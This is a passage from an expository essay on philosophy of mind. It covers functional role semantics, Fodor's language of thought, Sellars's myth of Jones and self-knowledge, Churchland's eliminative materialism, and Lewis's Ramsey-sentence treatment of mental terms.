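Sellars's idea that meaning is a kind of role developed into a family of theories known as functional role or conceptual role semantics. Their defenders disagree about where to locate the role. Gilbert Harman applied the idea directly to thoughts. In his view, the content of a concept depends on its role in perception, inference and the decisions that lead to action, and words get their meaning from the thoughts people use them to express. Harman thus kept Sellars's three kinds of move but agreed with Chisholm that thought comes before speech. Rosenthal objects that this leaves it unclear how anyone first identified a state as a thought.

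Ned Block argued in 1986 that what happens inside a thinker only partly fixes meaning. Suppose the rivers on a distant planet contain a liquid that looks and tastes like water but has a different chemical makeup. People there might reason about what they call "water" exactly as we do, but their word would refer to the other liquid. Block therefore combined a word's role in a person's reasoning with a second factor, the word's connection to things in the world. Sellars had counted people's responses to their surroundings as part of the word's role.

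Robert Brandom stayed closer to Sellars and treated public speech as prior to thought. On his account, a person who says "That's red" commits herself to other claims, such as that the thing is colored, and others may hold her to them or ask what entitles her to say it. Brandom, as quoted by O'Shea, reads Sellars as offering a "linguistic, social theory" of being aware of something as something. Such awareness takes more than being awake and responding differently to different things, so the parrot again lacks it.

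### Fodor's reversal

Jerry Fodor accepted that thinking resembles the use of a language, but he reversed the order of explanation. In *The Language of Thought* (1975), he argued that this inner language is innate and that people can learn English only because they already have it. Sellars had already called the inner speech in his account "Mentalese", and Rosenthal believes Sellars was the first to use the word.

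Jerry Fodor supposed that a child learning her first words, such as "red", has to guess what each word applies to and test the guess against what adults say. The right guess is that "red" applies to red things, and she cannot make this guess unless she can already represent things as red. If she had learned that earlier system of representation by guessing too, she would have needed another one before it, and so on. Fodor concluded that at least one system of representation must be innate.

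In 1956 Sellars warned that philosophers tend to imagine a child learning language as like one of us in a strange forest on a dark night, already dimly aware of the things around her and waiting to be told their names. He believed that training produces this awareness. Adults approve when she says "red" of a tomato and correct her when she says it of a cucumber, until she uses the word correctly and draws the right conclusions from it. If this kind of training is enough, Fodor's argument fails, because she would not have to guess what the word means. But it is doubtful that training is enough, given how much even a fourteen-month-old seems to bring to learning a word.

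Fodor and Zenon Pylyshyn later gave another reason to think that thoughts, like sentences, are built from parts. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John, as we would expect if both thoughts consist of the same parts in a different order. Rosenthal replies that people may have acquired this regularity by learning a language with rearrangeable words, and he sees no good reason to think it holds for animals without language. He also notes that Jones's theory does not require thoughts to have word-like parts, since Jones posits each thought to match what someone says with a whole sentence.

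### The objection from holism

Fodor also attacked the idea that roles fix meaning. If the content of a thought depends on its connections with all of a person's other thoughts, then a change in any of them changes that content. When the woman learns that her umbrella has a hole, her thought that it will rain no longer has quite the same effects, so on the strictest version of the theory its content has changed. Fodor and Ernest Lepore argued in 1992 that, on this view, no two people could ever believe the same thing, since no two people have exactly the same thoughts. This would make the generalizations of folk psychology of little use, because they are about what people do when they share a belief or a desire, such as the belief that it will rain.

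Rosenthal thinks the objection demands too much precision. We call two tomatoes red even though they are almost never exactly the same color, and two people's thoughts can likewise match well enough for any purpose we have. Fodor and Lepore had considered this kind of answer and argued that to say how closely two thoughts match, we must count the connections they share. But those connections lead to other thoughts that must themselves match, so we seem to need some thoughts with exactly the same content before we can start counting.

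A defender could instead say that only some connections fix meaning. The move from "red" to "colored" might belong to the meaning of "red", while the move from "red" to "ripe" depends on what someone knows about tomatoes. This would solve the problem if there were a principled way to separate analytic statements from empirical ones, but Rosenthal, following W. V. Quine, doubts that there is. Alternatively, Sellars could rely on perception and action to keep meanings stable. Whatever else the greenhouse pickers disagree about, they see and reach for the same tomatoes, so we can match their uses of "red" before comparing the rest of their beliefs. This helps less with words like "justice", which are less closely tied to what people see or do.

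### Animals and infants

If thoughts are about things because they resemble speech, it is unclear what to say about creatures that cannot speak. Sellars held in 1956 that all awareness of kinds and facts depends on language. If so, a dog that runs to the door at the sound of a key only seems to be aware that someone is coming.

Sellars later gave up the strong claim. In "Mental Events" (1981), from which O'Shea quotes, he proposed that an organism represents the world when it can map its surroundings and place itself and its behavior on the map. Natural selection can produce such organisms, and his example is bees. He thought humans are also born with a primitive system of this kind, and he called the idea of awareness before language "perfectly intelligible". O'Shea sees this as the same theory of meaning applied to a new case. A state still represents something because of its role in a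 larger system, but what the system evolved to do replaces the rules of a language. A bee's map can therefore be wrong even though nobody has taught the bee any rules for flying.

Sellars still saw a large difference between the bee and someone who can reason. He allowed that an animal might represent smoke in one place and fire in another, and move from the first representation to the second by habit. But without "if" or "all", it could not think that wherever there is smoke there is fire, or ask whether this is true. This view partly agrees with Fodor's, since it holds that something innate comes before language, but what is innate is more like a map than a language with words.

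The change also means Sellars can no longer argue that nobody could have noticed a thought before learning to speak simply because nobody could have noticed anything before then. He can still argue that noticing thoughts requires a concept of them, which a creature can lack even if it represents its surroundings. A bee, for example, can represent where the flowers are without representing that it does so.

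## How a theoretical word comes to report one's own mind

A bee can represent where the flowers are, but a person can also say what she is representing. If someone asks a woman at a window what she is thinking, she answers at once that it is going to rain, without first checking whether she has reached for her umbrella. Jones's theory, as he first teaches it, does not explain this, because it treats thoughts as things people infer from behavior. If that were the only way to know them, the woman would know her own thoughts no better than her neighbors do. In section 59 of his essay, Sellars describes how the ancestors went from inferring their thoughts to reporting them.

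### The training of Dick

Suppose Tom sees Dick glance at some dark clouds, stop work and pull a cover over the firewood. Using Jones's theory, Tom can conclude, "Dick is thinking that it will rain." Dick has learned the theory too, and by observing his own behavior he concludes, "I am thinking that it will rain." At this stage he is relying on the same evidence as Tom and has no advantage over him.

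Jones then trains Dick to report his own thoughts. He applauds when Dick says "I am thinking that it will rain" and Dick's behavior strongly supports it, and he frowns when it does not. Eventually Dick can describe his thoughts fairly reliably without observing his own behavior. The ancestors begin to say that each person has privileged access to his own thoughts, and the word "thought" now has a reporting use.

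Dick can come to know more about his own thoughts than Jones does, even though Jones has only Dick's behavior to go on when training him. Jones grades Dick's reports only when the behavioral evidence is clear. If a thought about rain prompts Dick's words on those occasions, a similar thought can prompt them later, when he is sitting still and Jones has no behavior to judge by. This works only if Dick really has inner states of roughly the kind Jones describes. If quite different things went on in him each time he covered the firewood, Jones's applause would not train him to respond to any one of them. Successful training would therefore be some evidence for the theory. To find out whether the training had succeeded, Jones would have to compare what Dick reports while sitting still with what he does afterward.

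Dick's access is privileged, but he can still be wrong. Garfield (1989), in *The Myth of Jones and the Mirror of Nature*, calls the privilege pragmatic. People's reports of their own thoughts are more reliable than other people's guesses and need correcting less often, but in any given case an onlooker may be right and the speaker wrong. If Dick says he is thinking about the harvest, but he keeps looking down the path his brother will take home and answers a question about corn with his brother's name, Tom could reasonably disbelieve him.

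Dick's thoughts are not private in principle either. Sellars wrote that the concept of a thought is as intersubjective as the concept of a positron, meaning that different people can apply the same concept on shared evidence. Only Dick can report his thought without inferring it, but learning the word included learning how thoughts are connected to behavior. This is how Sellars explains that others can know about an episode that is private in this limited sense.

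Sellars does not explain in the fable why the training works. He says it turns out that Dick can learn to do this, and adds in passing "need it have?" Triplett and deVries find it "rather troublingly mysterious" how Jones's pupils come to observe their thoughts directly. They compare the pupil to a Renaissance astronomer who at first uses Galileo's reasoning to infer that Jupiter has moons, and later feels that he just sees them. But the astronomer could see specks of light near Jupiter before he knew what they were. If Dick likewise had to notice something inside himself and then learn to call it a thought, Sellars would be close to the Cartesian account he wanted to replace.

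Sellars has to address this gap. *Psychological Nominalism and the Plausibility of Sellars's Myth of Jones* (Schiller 2007) points out that Sellars believes people must acquire awareness of their own mental states. Unless he can describe how they might have acquired it, it can seem that they must have had it all along. Sellars could reply that Dick does not need anything like the specks. A thought might cause him to say "I am thinking that it will rain" much as a fright causes a scream, without his first noticing a sign of the thought. This reply is coherent, but it does not explain why people can learn to respond to their thoughts in this way.

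### Theory and observation

Sellars thought the distinction between theoretical things, such as electrons, and observable things, such as tables, was one of method and not of kind. To call something theoretical is to say how people currently know about it. In 1846, for example, Urbain Le Verrier inferred from irregularities in the motion of Uranus that there must be another planet, and Johann Galle then found Neptune with a telescope. Neptune was the same sort of thing before and after Galle saw it, but astronomers could now also know about it by observation.

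Physicists can even learn to report things that never become visible in the way Neptune did. A cloud chamber is a sealed vessel of vapor that is ready to condense. When a charged particle flies through, it knocks electrons off atoms along its path, and droplets form around the charged atoms. A student sees a white trail and infers from its short, thick, straight shape that an alpha particle made it. An experienced physicist looks at the same trail and immediately says "alpha particle." She could give the student's reasons if challenged, but she did not have to go through them. Garfield counts seeing a particle in a cloud chamber as observation, even though it takes a theory to see it as a particle.

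Two physicists can look into the same chamber, but only Dick can report his thought in the way he does. Garfield defines a term as observational if it applies to something that different people can observe, so "thought" does not clearly qualify.

O'Shea distinguishes two senses in which Sellars separates theory from observation. In the loose sense, people observe whatever they can reliably report without inference. The physicist observes the particle in this sense, and Dick observes his thought. In the strict sense, people perceive only things with sensible qualities, such as color and shape, in the space around them. The physicist sees that the trail is white, but she cannot see the particle's color or shape, however much she practices. Dick's thought has no color or shape to see either. So a person can observe a thought in the loose sense even though it is theoretical in the strict sense.

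This distinction helps answer an objection to the theory-theory, the view that folk psychology is a theory or rests on one. The philosophers Shaun Gallagher and Dan Zahavi argue that we usually see that a friend is angry rather than infer it from his facial movements. A theory-theorist can accept this, because someone who has mastered a theory may no longer need to infer. But if so, the fact that a judgment feels immediate does not help us decide whether its concepts are theoretical.

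In the fable, Dick infers his own thoughts before he learns to report them. Some theory-theorists believe that real people also start by inferring their thoughts and stop needing to with practice. O'Shea argues that Sellars's account does not require anyone ever to have inferred his own thoughts. A man who mutters that a rope is frayed does not have to listen to himself to know what he is saying. Since Jones models thoughts on speech, his model already includes this kind of direct report. A child could therefore learn to report her thoughts directly from the start, using a concept that is still theoretical because it belongs to a way of explaining what people do.

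### When people misreport their reasons

Psychologists have tested how well people know why they do things. In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977) described an experiment presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They laid out four pairs of nylon stockings in a row and asked 52 people which pair was the best quality and why. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason. When asked whether position might have affected their choice, nearly everyone said it had not.

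Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people have little or no direct access to the processes behind their judgments. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, often one their culture supplies. In several other studies, people's explanations of their own responses resembled the guesses of outsiders who had only read or heard a description of the situation, so the participants seemed to have no advantage in explaining themselves.

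Later critics thought this conclusion was too strong. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller (1978), in *Limits on Perception of Cognitive Processes*, objected that it was hard to test. If someone correctly explained her own behavior, Nisbett and Wilson could always say she had guessed correctly, using the same theory as everyone else. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980), in *Verbal Reports as Data*, argued that accuracy depends on what people report and when. People can often say quite accurately what they are attending to while they solve a problem, but they do much worse when asked afterward about causes they never attended to.

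Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014), in *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making*, questioned whether the shoppers were wrong. A shopper who examined the stockings from left to right, and preferred each new pair to the last unless it seemed worse, would usually end up with the pair on the right. But her immediate reason for choosing it would be that it seemed best, and position would have affected her choice only through the order in which she looked. She might then be right that she chose the pair for its quality, although she would be missing part of the explanation.

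Shoppers in Nisbett and Wilson's experiment had to say what caused a choice. Jones teaches Dick a different ability, which is to report what he is thinking, for example that it will rain. A shopper who says "I thought this pair had the finest knit" may be right that she had this thought but wrong about why she had it. Nisbett and Wilson allowed that people know a good deal about their current sensations, plans and evaluations, and about what they are attending to. To challenge Sellars's claim that trained reports of thoughts are reliable, a psychologist would need evidence that people are often wrong about what they are thinking, not just about why they are thinking it.

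The experiment supports Sellars's view that a sincere and immediate statement about oneself can be mistaken, but it also raises a problem missing from the fable. Suppose Jones tried to teach Dick to report his reasons as well as his thoughts. Jones would applaud the explanations that his own theory made plausible. If none of the ancestors suspected that position affected choices, he would applaud Dick for saying he chose a hide because it was the softest and frown if Dick said he chose it because it was on the right, even if its position had influenced Dick's choice. Training can make Dick better than Jones at detecting thoughts that Jones's theory describes correctly, but where the theory is wrong, it could teach him to repeat Jones's errors fluently.

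### Reporting a belief by looking at the world

When someone asks the woman whether she believes it will rain, she is likely to look at the sky. Gareth Evans made this observation about belief in 1982, and Robert Gordon built an account of self-report on it. In *Ascent routines for propositional attitudes* (2007), Gordon argues that speakers can report a mental state by reusing the process that leads them to say something simpler. Whatever leads the woman to say "It's going to rain" can also lead her to say "I believe it's going to rain", so she does not have to inspect her mind or apply a theory of behavior to herself.

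Gordon was also a founder of the simulation theory. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Folk Psychology as Mental Simulation* dates the theory's modern form to papers that he and Jane Heal published in 1986. The theory holds that people often understand others by imagining themselves in their place. To work out what a sailor believes about the weather, the woman can imagine standing on his deck and then ask herself whether it will rain. If people understand others this way, they may not need the theory that Jones invented. In his abstract for *Sellars's Ryleans Revisited* (2000), Gordon says that Sellars's essay introduced the theory-theory but "did not exactly endorse" it.

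The philosopher Alvin Goldman objected that Gordon's procedure works for belief but for few other attitudes. The woman may learn by looking at the sky whether she believes it will rain, but not whether she hopes it will. She also has to know that her attitude is a hope and not a belief, and Goldman thought this required her to recognize something about her own state. Gordon replied that the objection depends on an assumption his account does not need, and he offered a general way to find a simpler utterance for any attitude. This might work for desire, since a child who already says "More juice!" could learn to say "I want more juice" instead, without first discovering a desire inside herself.

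Gordon also cites Holger Diessel and Michael Tomasello, who found that when young children begin to say "I think", they mostly use it to soften a claim, as an adult might say "maybe". This suggests that children can use words for mental states before they know much about minds. It does not show how they come to understand that a belief can be false, which they need to explain why someone looks for a toy in the wrong place.

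Gordon's account could also help explain the part of the fable that Triplett and deVries found mysterious. Dick does not have to find a thought inside himself if the process that would lead him to say "It will rain" can also lead him to say "I am thinking that it will rain". But this works less well for some of the inner episodes that interested Sellars. The woman may remember that it occurred to her at ten past eight that it would rain. She can look at the sky now to work out what to believe, but not to find out what she was thinking then, or that she has been daydreaming about a storm she does not expect.

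### Professing a belief and introspecting one

Garfield also thinks that people seldom look inward to say what they believe, but he accepts more of Jones's theory than Gordon does. Garfield reads the fable as extending Descartes's doubt about the outside world to thoughts. We use learned concepts to recognize a thought, just as we do to recognize a tree, and we can make mistakes in either case. But we can use a concept without making an inference. For example, we can see a tree without first noticing our sensations and working out what caused them. Introspection can likewise be theory-laden, or dependent on concepts from a theory, without being an inference.

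Garfield contrasts this with John Locke's view that the mind observes its own operations through an inner sense. Suppose Dick first perceived something inside himself and then used Jones's theory to infer that it was a thought. Garfield argues that Dick would need a premise about what he had perceived, so he would already have to be aware of it as a particular kind of thing. This would bring back the given, which Sellars set out to reject. Garfield makes this criticism of Churchland, who argued that introspection is not certain because it is theory-laden. Churchland could answer that an inner state causes a trained response without any such premise.

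In Garfield's view, most statements that begin "I believe" are not introspective. Someone who says "I believe that snow is white" is usually just saying that snow is white, perhaps a little more cautiously. Garfield calls this professing a belief. Much less often, people work out what they believe from their own behavior, as a patient in psychotherapy might conclude that he has long believed his father wants to kill him. The patient reaches this conclusion the same way he would reach one about another person, and he has no special authority about it. People can also say directly that a thought has just crossed their minds, even if they don't believe it.

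Garfield uses this distinction to explain why it is odd to say "It's raining, but I don't believe it". G. E. Moore noticed that this sentence could be true, since it may be raining while the speaker believes it is dry, but nobody can sensibly assert it. If "I believe" normally serves to profess something, the speaker is saying that it is raining and then taking it back. The conflict disappears when the speaker is drawing a conclusion about himself, so the patient can say, "My father doesn't want to kill me, but apparently I believe he does."

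But even in ordinary cases, someone who says "I believe" must be doing more than professing. Suppose the woman says at eight in the morning, "I believe it will rain", and the day stays dry. That evening she says, "This morning I believed it would rain". The evening statement is true despite the dry day, so it must be about her and not the weather. It also seems to confirm what she said at eight. Garfield quotes Ludwig Wittgenstein's remark that one would like to deny that "I believe" is really the present tense of "I believed". Unless we deny this, we have to allow that in the morning she was describing her own state as well as making a claim about the weather.

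## Churchland's claim that folk psychology is an empirical theory

In *Eliminative Materialism and the Propositional Attitudes*, Paul Churchland (1981) argued that people use an empirical theory when they talk about beliefs. A woman uses it when she reports that she believed it would rain, and her neighbors use it when they cite that belief to explain why she took an umbrella. Churchland, a Canadian philosopher who had studied under Sellars, had already defended parts of this view in a 1970 article on action and in a 1979 book, *Scientific Realism and the Plasticity of Mind*. He was surprised that people resisted the idea, since common sense has contained many theories. People once took for granted that a moving object soon stops unless something pushes it, and this is easy to call a theory now that we know it is false.

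### From explanations to laws

Churchland begins with the fact that ordinary people explain and predict one another's behavior remarkably well in terms of beliefs, desires, fears and intentions. He then claims that explanations presuppose laws, at least "rough and ready" ones, that connect whatever the explanation mentions with the behavior. Since people seldom state these laws, he concludes that they share a tacit grasp of a large body of them. In a passage that Garfield quotes from the 1979 book, Churchland says he sees no other way to explain the ability.

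The claim about laws becomes more plausible when we ask why only some of a person's beliefs explain her action. When the woman took her umbrella, she believed that it would rain and that Ottawa is the capital of Canada, but only the first belief explains why she took it. The difference seems to be that people who expect rain and want to stay dry generally take umbrellas, whereas beliefs about capital cities have no such effect. The same generalization supports the claim that she would have left the umbrella at home if she had expected sunshine.

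The inference from people's success at predicting and explaining behavior to a shared body of laws is less secure. According to the simulation theory, someone might predict what a sailor will do by imagining himself in the sailor's place, without needing laws about sailors. Churchland himself mentions that people can catch a fly ball on the run, though few of them know any equations for its flight. However, a person who explains that a woman took an umbrella because she expected rain has made a claim that others can dispute, and to defend it he will probably have to say what such expectations usually lead to. Churchland's argument is therefore stronger for explanation than for prediction.

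### Four sample laws

Churchland states four laws of folk psychology, numbered (2) to (5). He includes a law of mechanics as (1) for comparison, because he thinks propositions play the same role in psychological laws as numbers do in physical laws. In his notation, "(x)" means "for every person x" and "(p)" means "for every proposition p". "~" means "not", "&" means "and", and "A ⊃ B" means "if A, then B".

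- Anyone who fears that something is the case wants it not to be the case.
  (2) (x)(p)[(x fears that p) ⊃ (x desires that ~p)]
- Anyone who hopes for something and discovers that it is so is pleased.
  (3) (x)(p)[((x hopes that p) & (x discovers that p)) ⊃ (x is pleased that p)]
- People believe what follows from their other beliefs by a simple "if … then" step, unless something such as confusion or distraction interferes.
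  (4) (x)(p)(q)[((x believes that p) & (x believes that (if p then q))) ⊃ (barring confusion, distraction, etc., x believes that q)]
- People do what they believe will get them what they want, if they can and nothing else they want or prefer stands in the way.
  (5) (x)(p)(q)[((x desires that p) & (x believes that (if q then p)) & (x is able to bring it about that q)) ⊃ (barring conflicting desires or preferred strategies, x brings it about that q)]

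These laws are enough to predict what the woman will do. Suppose she believes it will rain, and that if it rains she will get wet without an umbrella. By law (4), she will believe that she will get wet without an umbrella. She fears getting wet, so by law (2) she wants to stay dry. She believes she will stay dry if she takes the umbrella, and it is within reach, so by law (5) she takes it. If she hopes to find her shoes dry when she arrives, and does, then by law (3) she will be pleased.

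Much of this prediction depends on the hedge in law (5). On a sunny morning she still wants to stay dry, believes that she will stay dry if she takes the umbrella, and is able to take it. The law would predict that she will take it if she did not prefer another strategy, walking out without it. Her belief that it will rain matters because it rules out that strategy.

### The law of action from 1970

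Churchland had spelled out this hedge in more detail in his 1970 article, *The Logical Character of Action-Explanations*. Carvalho (1993), in *Paul M. Churchland*, describes how he arrived at the law. He took an explanation of the form "X did A because he wanted G" and considered the objections someone might reasonably raise to it. Each kind of objection gave him a condition that the explanation must satisfy. Campbell (1993), in *Reasons, Causes, and Eliminative Materialism*, lists six, which in slightly simpler words are:

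1. X wants G.
2. X believes that doing A is a way to achieve G in the circumstances.
3. X does not believe that any other way of achieving G is at least as preferable as A.
4. X has no other want, or set of wants, that overrides his want for G in the circumstances.
5. X knows how to do A.
6. X is able to do A.

According to the law, if all six conditions hold for a person X, a goal G and an action A, then X does A. Condition 3 fails on the sunny morning, because the woman thinks she would stay dry just as well without the umbrella and would rather have her hands free. Condition 4 fails if it is raining but she wants to leave the umbrella for a guest more than she wants to stay dry. Condition 5 excludes a man who could turn the dial of a safe to the right numbers but does not know what they are. Condition 6 fails if the woman's umbrella is locked in someone else's car. As Carvalho points out,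 a person who denies one of the first four conditions is asking for a different explanation of what X did. Someone who denies condition 5 or 6 is denying that X performed A as an action at all.

Carvalho tests the law on an example from Chisholm. A man wants to inherit a fortune and believes he must kill his uncle to get it. This agitates him so much that he loses control of his car and kills a pedestrian, who happens to be his uncle. His desire and belief caused the death, but he did not kill his uncle intentionally. Carvalho argues that the case is not an exception to the law, because the man was not trying to kill anyone at that moment and could not control the car.

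Churchland also had to answer the philosopher William Dray, who thought that we explain an action by showing that it was reasonable given the person's beliefs and aims, and that we need no law to do so. Campbell gives the example of a man who boils water because he wants coffee. Boiling the water also raises its vapor pressure, but if the man has never heard of vapor pressure, it would be odd to say that he raised it because he wanted coffee. Churchland accepted that the action looks reasonable only when described as boiling water. But he thought the man's desire still helps to explain why the pressure rose, because we can deduce the rise from the law of action and the fact that boiling water raises its vapor pressure. He concluded that the law explains the action and that reasonableness is an additional feature of actions.

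He also objected that Dray's account cannot support claims about what people would have done if they had wanted or believed something else. This is a good objection. We may know that it would have been reasonable for the woman to leave her umbrella at home on a sunny day, but we cannot conclude that she would have left it unless people generally do what seems reasonable to them.

Churchland denies that any of these laws is analytic, although he said in 1970 that we could hardly give up the law of action without wrecking our understanding of wanting and believing.

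### What the claim is supposed to explain

Churchland thought that treating folk psychology as a theory would solve several old problems, beginning with how mental words get their meaning. On his view, a theoretical term gets its meaning from the laws in which it appears. To understand "electric field", for example, a student has to learn the principles that describe what electric fields do. Campbell gives Churchland's example of Michael, who sits on a tack and winces. To explain the wince, we rely on two generalizations, that people tend to feel pain where something has just injured them, and that people who feel a sudden sharp pain tend to wince. Someone who has mastered enough generalizations of this kind knows what "pain" means. Philosophical behaviorists had also tied mental words to behavior, but Churchland does not regard the connections as analytic, and he gives just as much weight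 to the connections between mental states.

Churchland answers the problem of other minds by treating the claim that other people have mental states as an explanatory hypothesis. A neighbor cannot deduce from a woman's movements that she expects rain, and Churchland thinks it risky for the neighbor to generalize from his own mind alone. But the neighbor can suppose that she expects rain and see whether this explains her behavior better than rival hypotheses do. If she takes an umbrella, brings in the washing and tells the postman to hurry, it explains her behavior better than the hypothesis that she is tidying the house. Because such hypotheses usually succeed, it is reasonable to believe that other people have beliefs and desires. A Martian whose own psychology was quite unlike ours could reach the same conclusion.

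Churchland describes introspection much as the fable describes Dick's training. He calls an introspective judgment an acquired habit of responding to one's own inner states with certain concepts. Like Sellars, he thinks a baby can have a feeling without being able to judge that it has one. Our judgments about ourselves are therefore only as good as the theory that supplies their concepts. Churchland compares our certainty that we have beliefs with ancient people's certainty that they could see the sphere of the stars turning.

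He also thought the claim clarified the dispute about mind and body, which becomes a dispute about what will happen to folk psychology when neuroscience is complete:

- Identity theorists expect scientists to find that mental states are brain states.
- Dualists expect folk psychology to survive because it describes something nonphysical.
- Functionalists expect it to survive because it describes an abstract organization that many different physical systems could share.
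- Eliminative materialists, such as Churchland, expect a better theory to replace it.

### From "it is a theory" to "it could be false"

If folk psychology is an empirical theory, then evidence could count against it, however obvious it seems. This alone would show only that some of its laws might need correcting. Churchland needs his account of meaning to conclude that there may be no beliefs at all. If "belief" means a state that roughly obeys these laws, and nothing in people does, then nobody has any beliefs. No one can refute this by looking inward, since they would be using the concept in question to describe what they found.

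The history of heat shows how scientists can come to reject the entities a theory posits. As Campbell recounts, scientists in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries explained heating and cooling by the movement of a fluid called caloric. The kinetic theory explained the same facts better by the motion of molecules, and physicists concluded that caloric did not exist. They still accepted that heat existed, but identified it with molecular motion. An identity theorist hopes that neuroscience will similarly identify beliefs with brain states.

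Churchland gives three grounds for suspecting that beliefs, like caloric, will turn out not to exist. First, folk psychology explains little or nothing about mental illness, sleep, creative imagination, memory, how people see depth, or how infants and animals learn. Second, it explains human behavior scarcely better than it did in Sophocles's time, and its scope has shrunk as people stopped attributing anger to the wind and jealousy to the moon. Third, it fits badly with the rest of science. Physics, chemistry, evolutionary theory and neuroscience are growing together into a single account of human beings, but beliefs and desires have no place in it so far.

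The first of these grounds is weaker than it looks, as Churchland partly acknowledges. He says the failures do not yet show that folk psychology is false, only that it is superficial. We do not reject the kinetic theory of gases because it fails to explain magnetism, and folk psychology may never have been a theory of sleep. Its long stability could mean that it has stagnated, or that it already worked well enough for everyday purposes. Its lack of connection with other sciences is more serious, but this could change as neuroscience develops. Churchland also relied on the success of folk psychology to answer the skeptic about other minds. He can consistently say that it succeeds with everyday actions, such as taking an umbrella, and fails with memory, but the more he emphasizes its failures, the weaker this answer becomes. At one point he concludes only that elimination is a serious possibility,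 although he soon afterwards calls the theory "quite probably" false.

It is also unclear exactly what would be false. Stich and Ravenscroft (1994), in *What is folk psychology?*, argue that the name is ambiguous. It could refer to the generalizations implicit in what people say about one another, or to whatever inside them enables their predictions. If what enables the predictions turned out to be a store of false information, the generalizations could still be true. If it was a skill for simulating other people, it might not be something that can be true or false. Churchland's later views make this harder for him. According to Campbell, he came to reject the idea that explaining something means deducing it from laws, because that idea represents knowledge as a set of sentences, which he considered an assumption of folk psychology itself. He still thought the generalizations were causal.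 But if people's tacit knowledge does not consist of anything like sentences, it is less clear in what sense they share a body of laws.

### Whether Sellars held the theory-theory

Churchland took a good deal from Sellars, including the idea that people learn to recognize their own thoughts and can be wrong about them. But Garfield counts four books published between 1979 and 1988, including one of his own and one of Churchland's, that all claimed Sellars as an ancestor and disagreed about almost everything else, including whether there are beliefs. The theory-theory also has roots independent of the fable. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, cognitive scientists who had given up behaviorism proposed that people handle physical objects using an internally represented "folk physics". It was natural for them to propose a folk psychology to explain how people understand one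 another.

deVries (2006), in *Folk psychology, theories, and the Sellarsian roots*, finds some truth and some falsehood in the common description of Sellars as the father of the theory-theory. Sellars's original proposal, in deVries's account, was that psychological concepts are like theoretical concepts, and later researchers have both built on this and departed from it. deVries also separates this philosophical proposal from questions about how children acquire the concepts or what goes on in people when they use them. This seems right, since Sellars did not claim, as Churchland does, that the woman's neighbor relies on a body of tacit laws when he explains why she took the umbrella.

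Garfield argues that Churchland confuses the origin of mental words with their present use. In the fable, "thought" begins as a theoretical term, but everyone learns to use it and it becomes part of what Sellars called the manifest image, the refined common-sense picture of the world. Garfield compares it to "nervous", which was once a technical term in a medical theory and is now an everyday word. We do not stop describing someone as nervous about an exam when we learn that the theory was wrong. Garfield thinks "belief" is similarly independent of the theory that introduced it.

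The comparison shows that a word can outlive its theory, but some everyday words should not. People in early modern Europe called their neighbors witches without consulting any theory, but none of those neighbors had a witch's powers. "Nervous" survived because people could recognize the state it describes without the medical theory. Garfield needs people to be able to recognize beliefs without a theory too, and the fable only partly supports this, because Jones used his theory to decide which of Dick's reports were right. Garfield is therefore correct that the fable alone does not support elimination, but the fable does not rule it out either.

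Mitch Parsell similarly claims that Sellars used theoretical reasoning only as a model for the way people understand one another, and never held that the concepts of thought and belief are theoretical. Parsell concludes that no scientific theory could replace them. His reading of Sellars agrees with Sellars's two disclaimers, at least as they apply to the concepts we have now. But the conclusion does not follow, because Sellars thought that science could replace a concept even if people apply it directly. For example, he believed that, strictly speaking, physical objects do not have colors of the kind people see in them, although nobody infers that a tomato is red.

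As the Stanford Encyclopedia's article on Sellars explains, he held that a good theory gives us reason to believe in the things it posits. So he could also have accepted that thoughts are still posits without doubting that they are real. Churchland's three grounds for suspicion are reasons to doubt that folk psychology is a good enough theory to justify believing in the thoughts it posits.

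## Lewis's account of mental terms as defined by platitudes

If folk psychology contains serious mistakes, whether there are any beliefs depends on how much of the theory has to be true for the word "belief" to name something. In *Psychophysical and Theoretical Identifications*, the American philosopher David Lewis (1972) took a position between Churchland's view that the theory's generalizations are empirical laws and the view that they are true by meaning. Lewis thought meaning guarantees only that if beliefs and pains exist, most of what everyone knows about them is true.

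### The detective's story

Lewis begins with a detective in the drawing room of a country house, explaining the death of a Mr. Body. He says X, Y and Z conspired to murder Body. Seventeen years earlier, in the gold fields of Uganda, X was Body's partner. On Tuesday night at 11:17, Y set a time bomb in the attic. Seventeen minutes later X met Z in the billiard room and gave him a lead pipe, and just as the bomb went off X fired three shots into the study.

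Nobody in the room has heard the names "X", "Y" and "Z" before, but everyone can follow the story. They understand "X" as a name for whoever did the things the detective says X did. Suppose they then learn that Plum, Peacock and Mustard did what the detective says X, Y and Z did, respectively, and that no other three people did. They have to conclude that X is Plum, because this follows from what they have learned, whether or not it makes for a simpler account of the crime.

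Lewis calls "X", "Y" and "Z" theoretical terms because a theory introduced them. The other words in the story are those its hearers already understood, and they need not refer to observable things. X is an ordinary person, so the new names don't stand for anything ghostly. Sellars likewise thought that whether something is theoretical depends on how people know about it, not on what kind of thing it is.

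### Building a Ramsey sentence

Lewis treats everyday psychology as if it were a story of this kind. Its sentences are platitudes, which everyone knows and knows that everyone else knows. Most of them describe how stimuli, mental states and behavior cause one another, and some classify mental states, such as "toothache is a kind of pain". A full list would be very long, but three platitudes are enough to show the method:

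1. A burned hand tends to cause pain.
2. Pain tends to cause a desire for relief.
3. Cold water in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause the belief that there is cold water nearby, and this belief and the desire for relief together tend to make her put her hand in the water.

The theoretical terms are "pain", "the desire for relief" and "the belief that there is cold water nearby". The third platitude mentions open eyes rather than seeing because "sees" is a mental word, and the old vocabulary should cover only stimuli, behavior and causes.

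To begin, join the platitudes into one long sentence, T[pain, desire, belief]. Next, replace each mental term with a variable wherever it occurs:

A burned hand tends to cause x; x tends to cause y; cold water in front of a person's open eyes tends to cause z; and y and z together tend to make her put her hand in the water.

This formula, T[x, y, z], is not yet true or false. It is like a form with three blanks, which some sets of three states would fill correctly and others would not. The last step is to claim that at least one set does:

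∃x ∃y ∃z T[x, y, z]

Here "∃x" means "there is a state x such that". The result is the theory's Ramsey sentence, named after the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey. It contains no mental terms, but it still implies that people who burn a hand with cold water in view tend to put the hand in the water. In general, any statement that follows from a theory and contains no theoretical terms also follows from the theory's Ramsey sentence.

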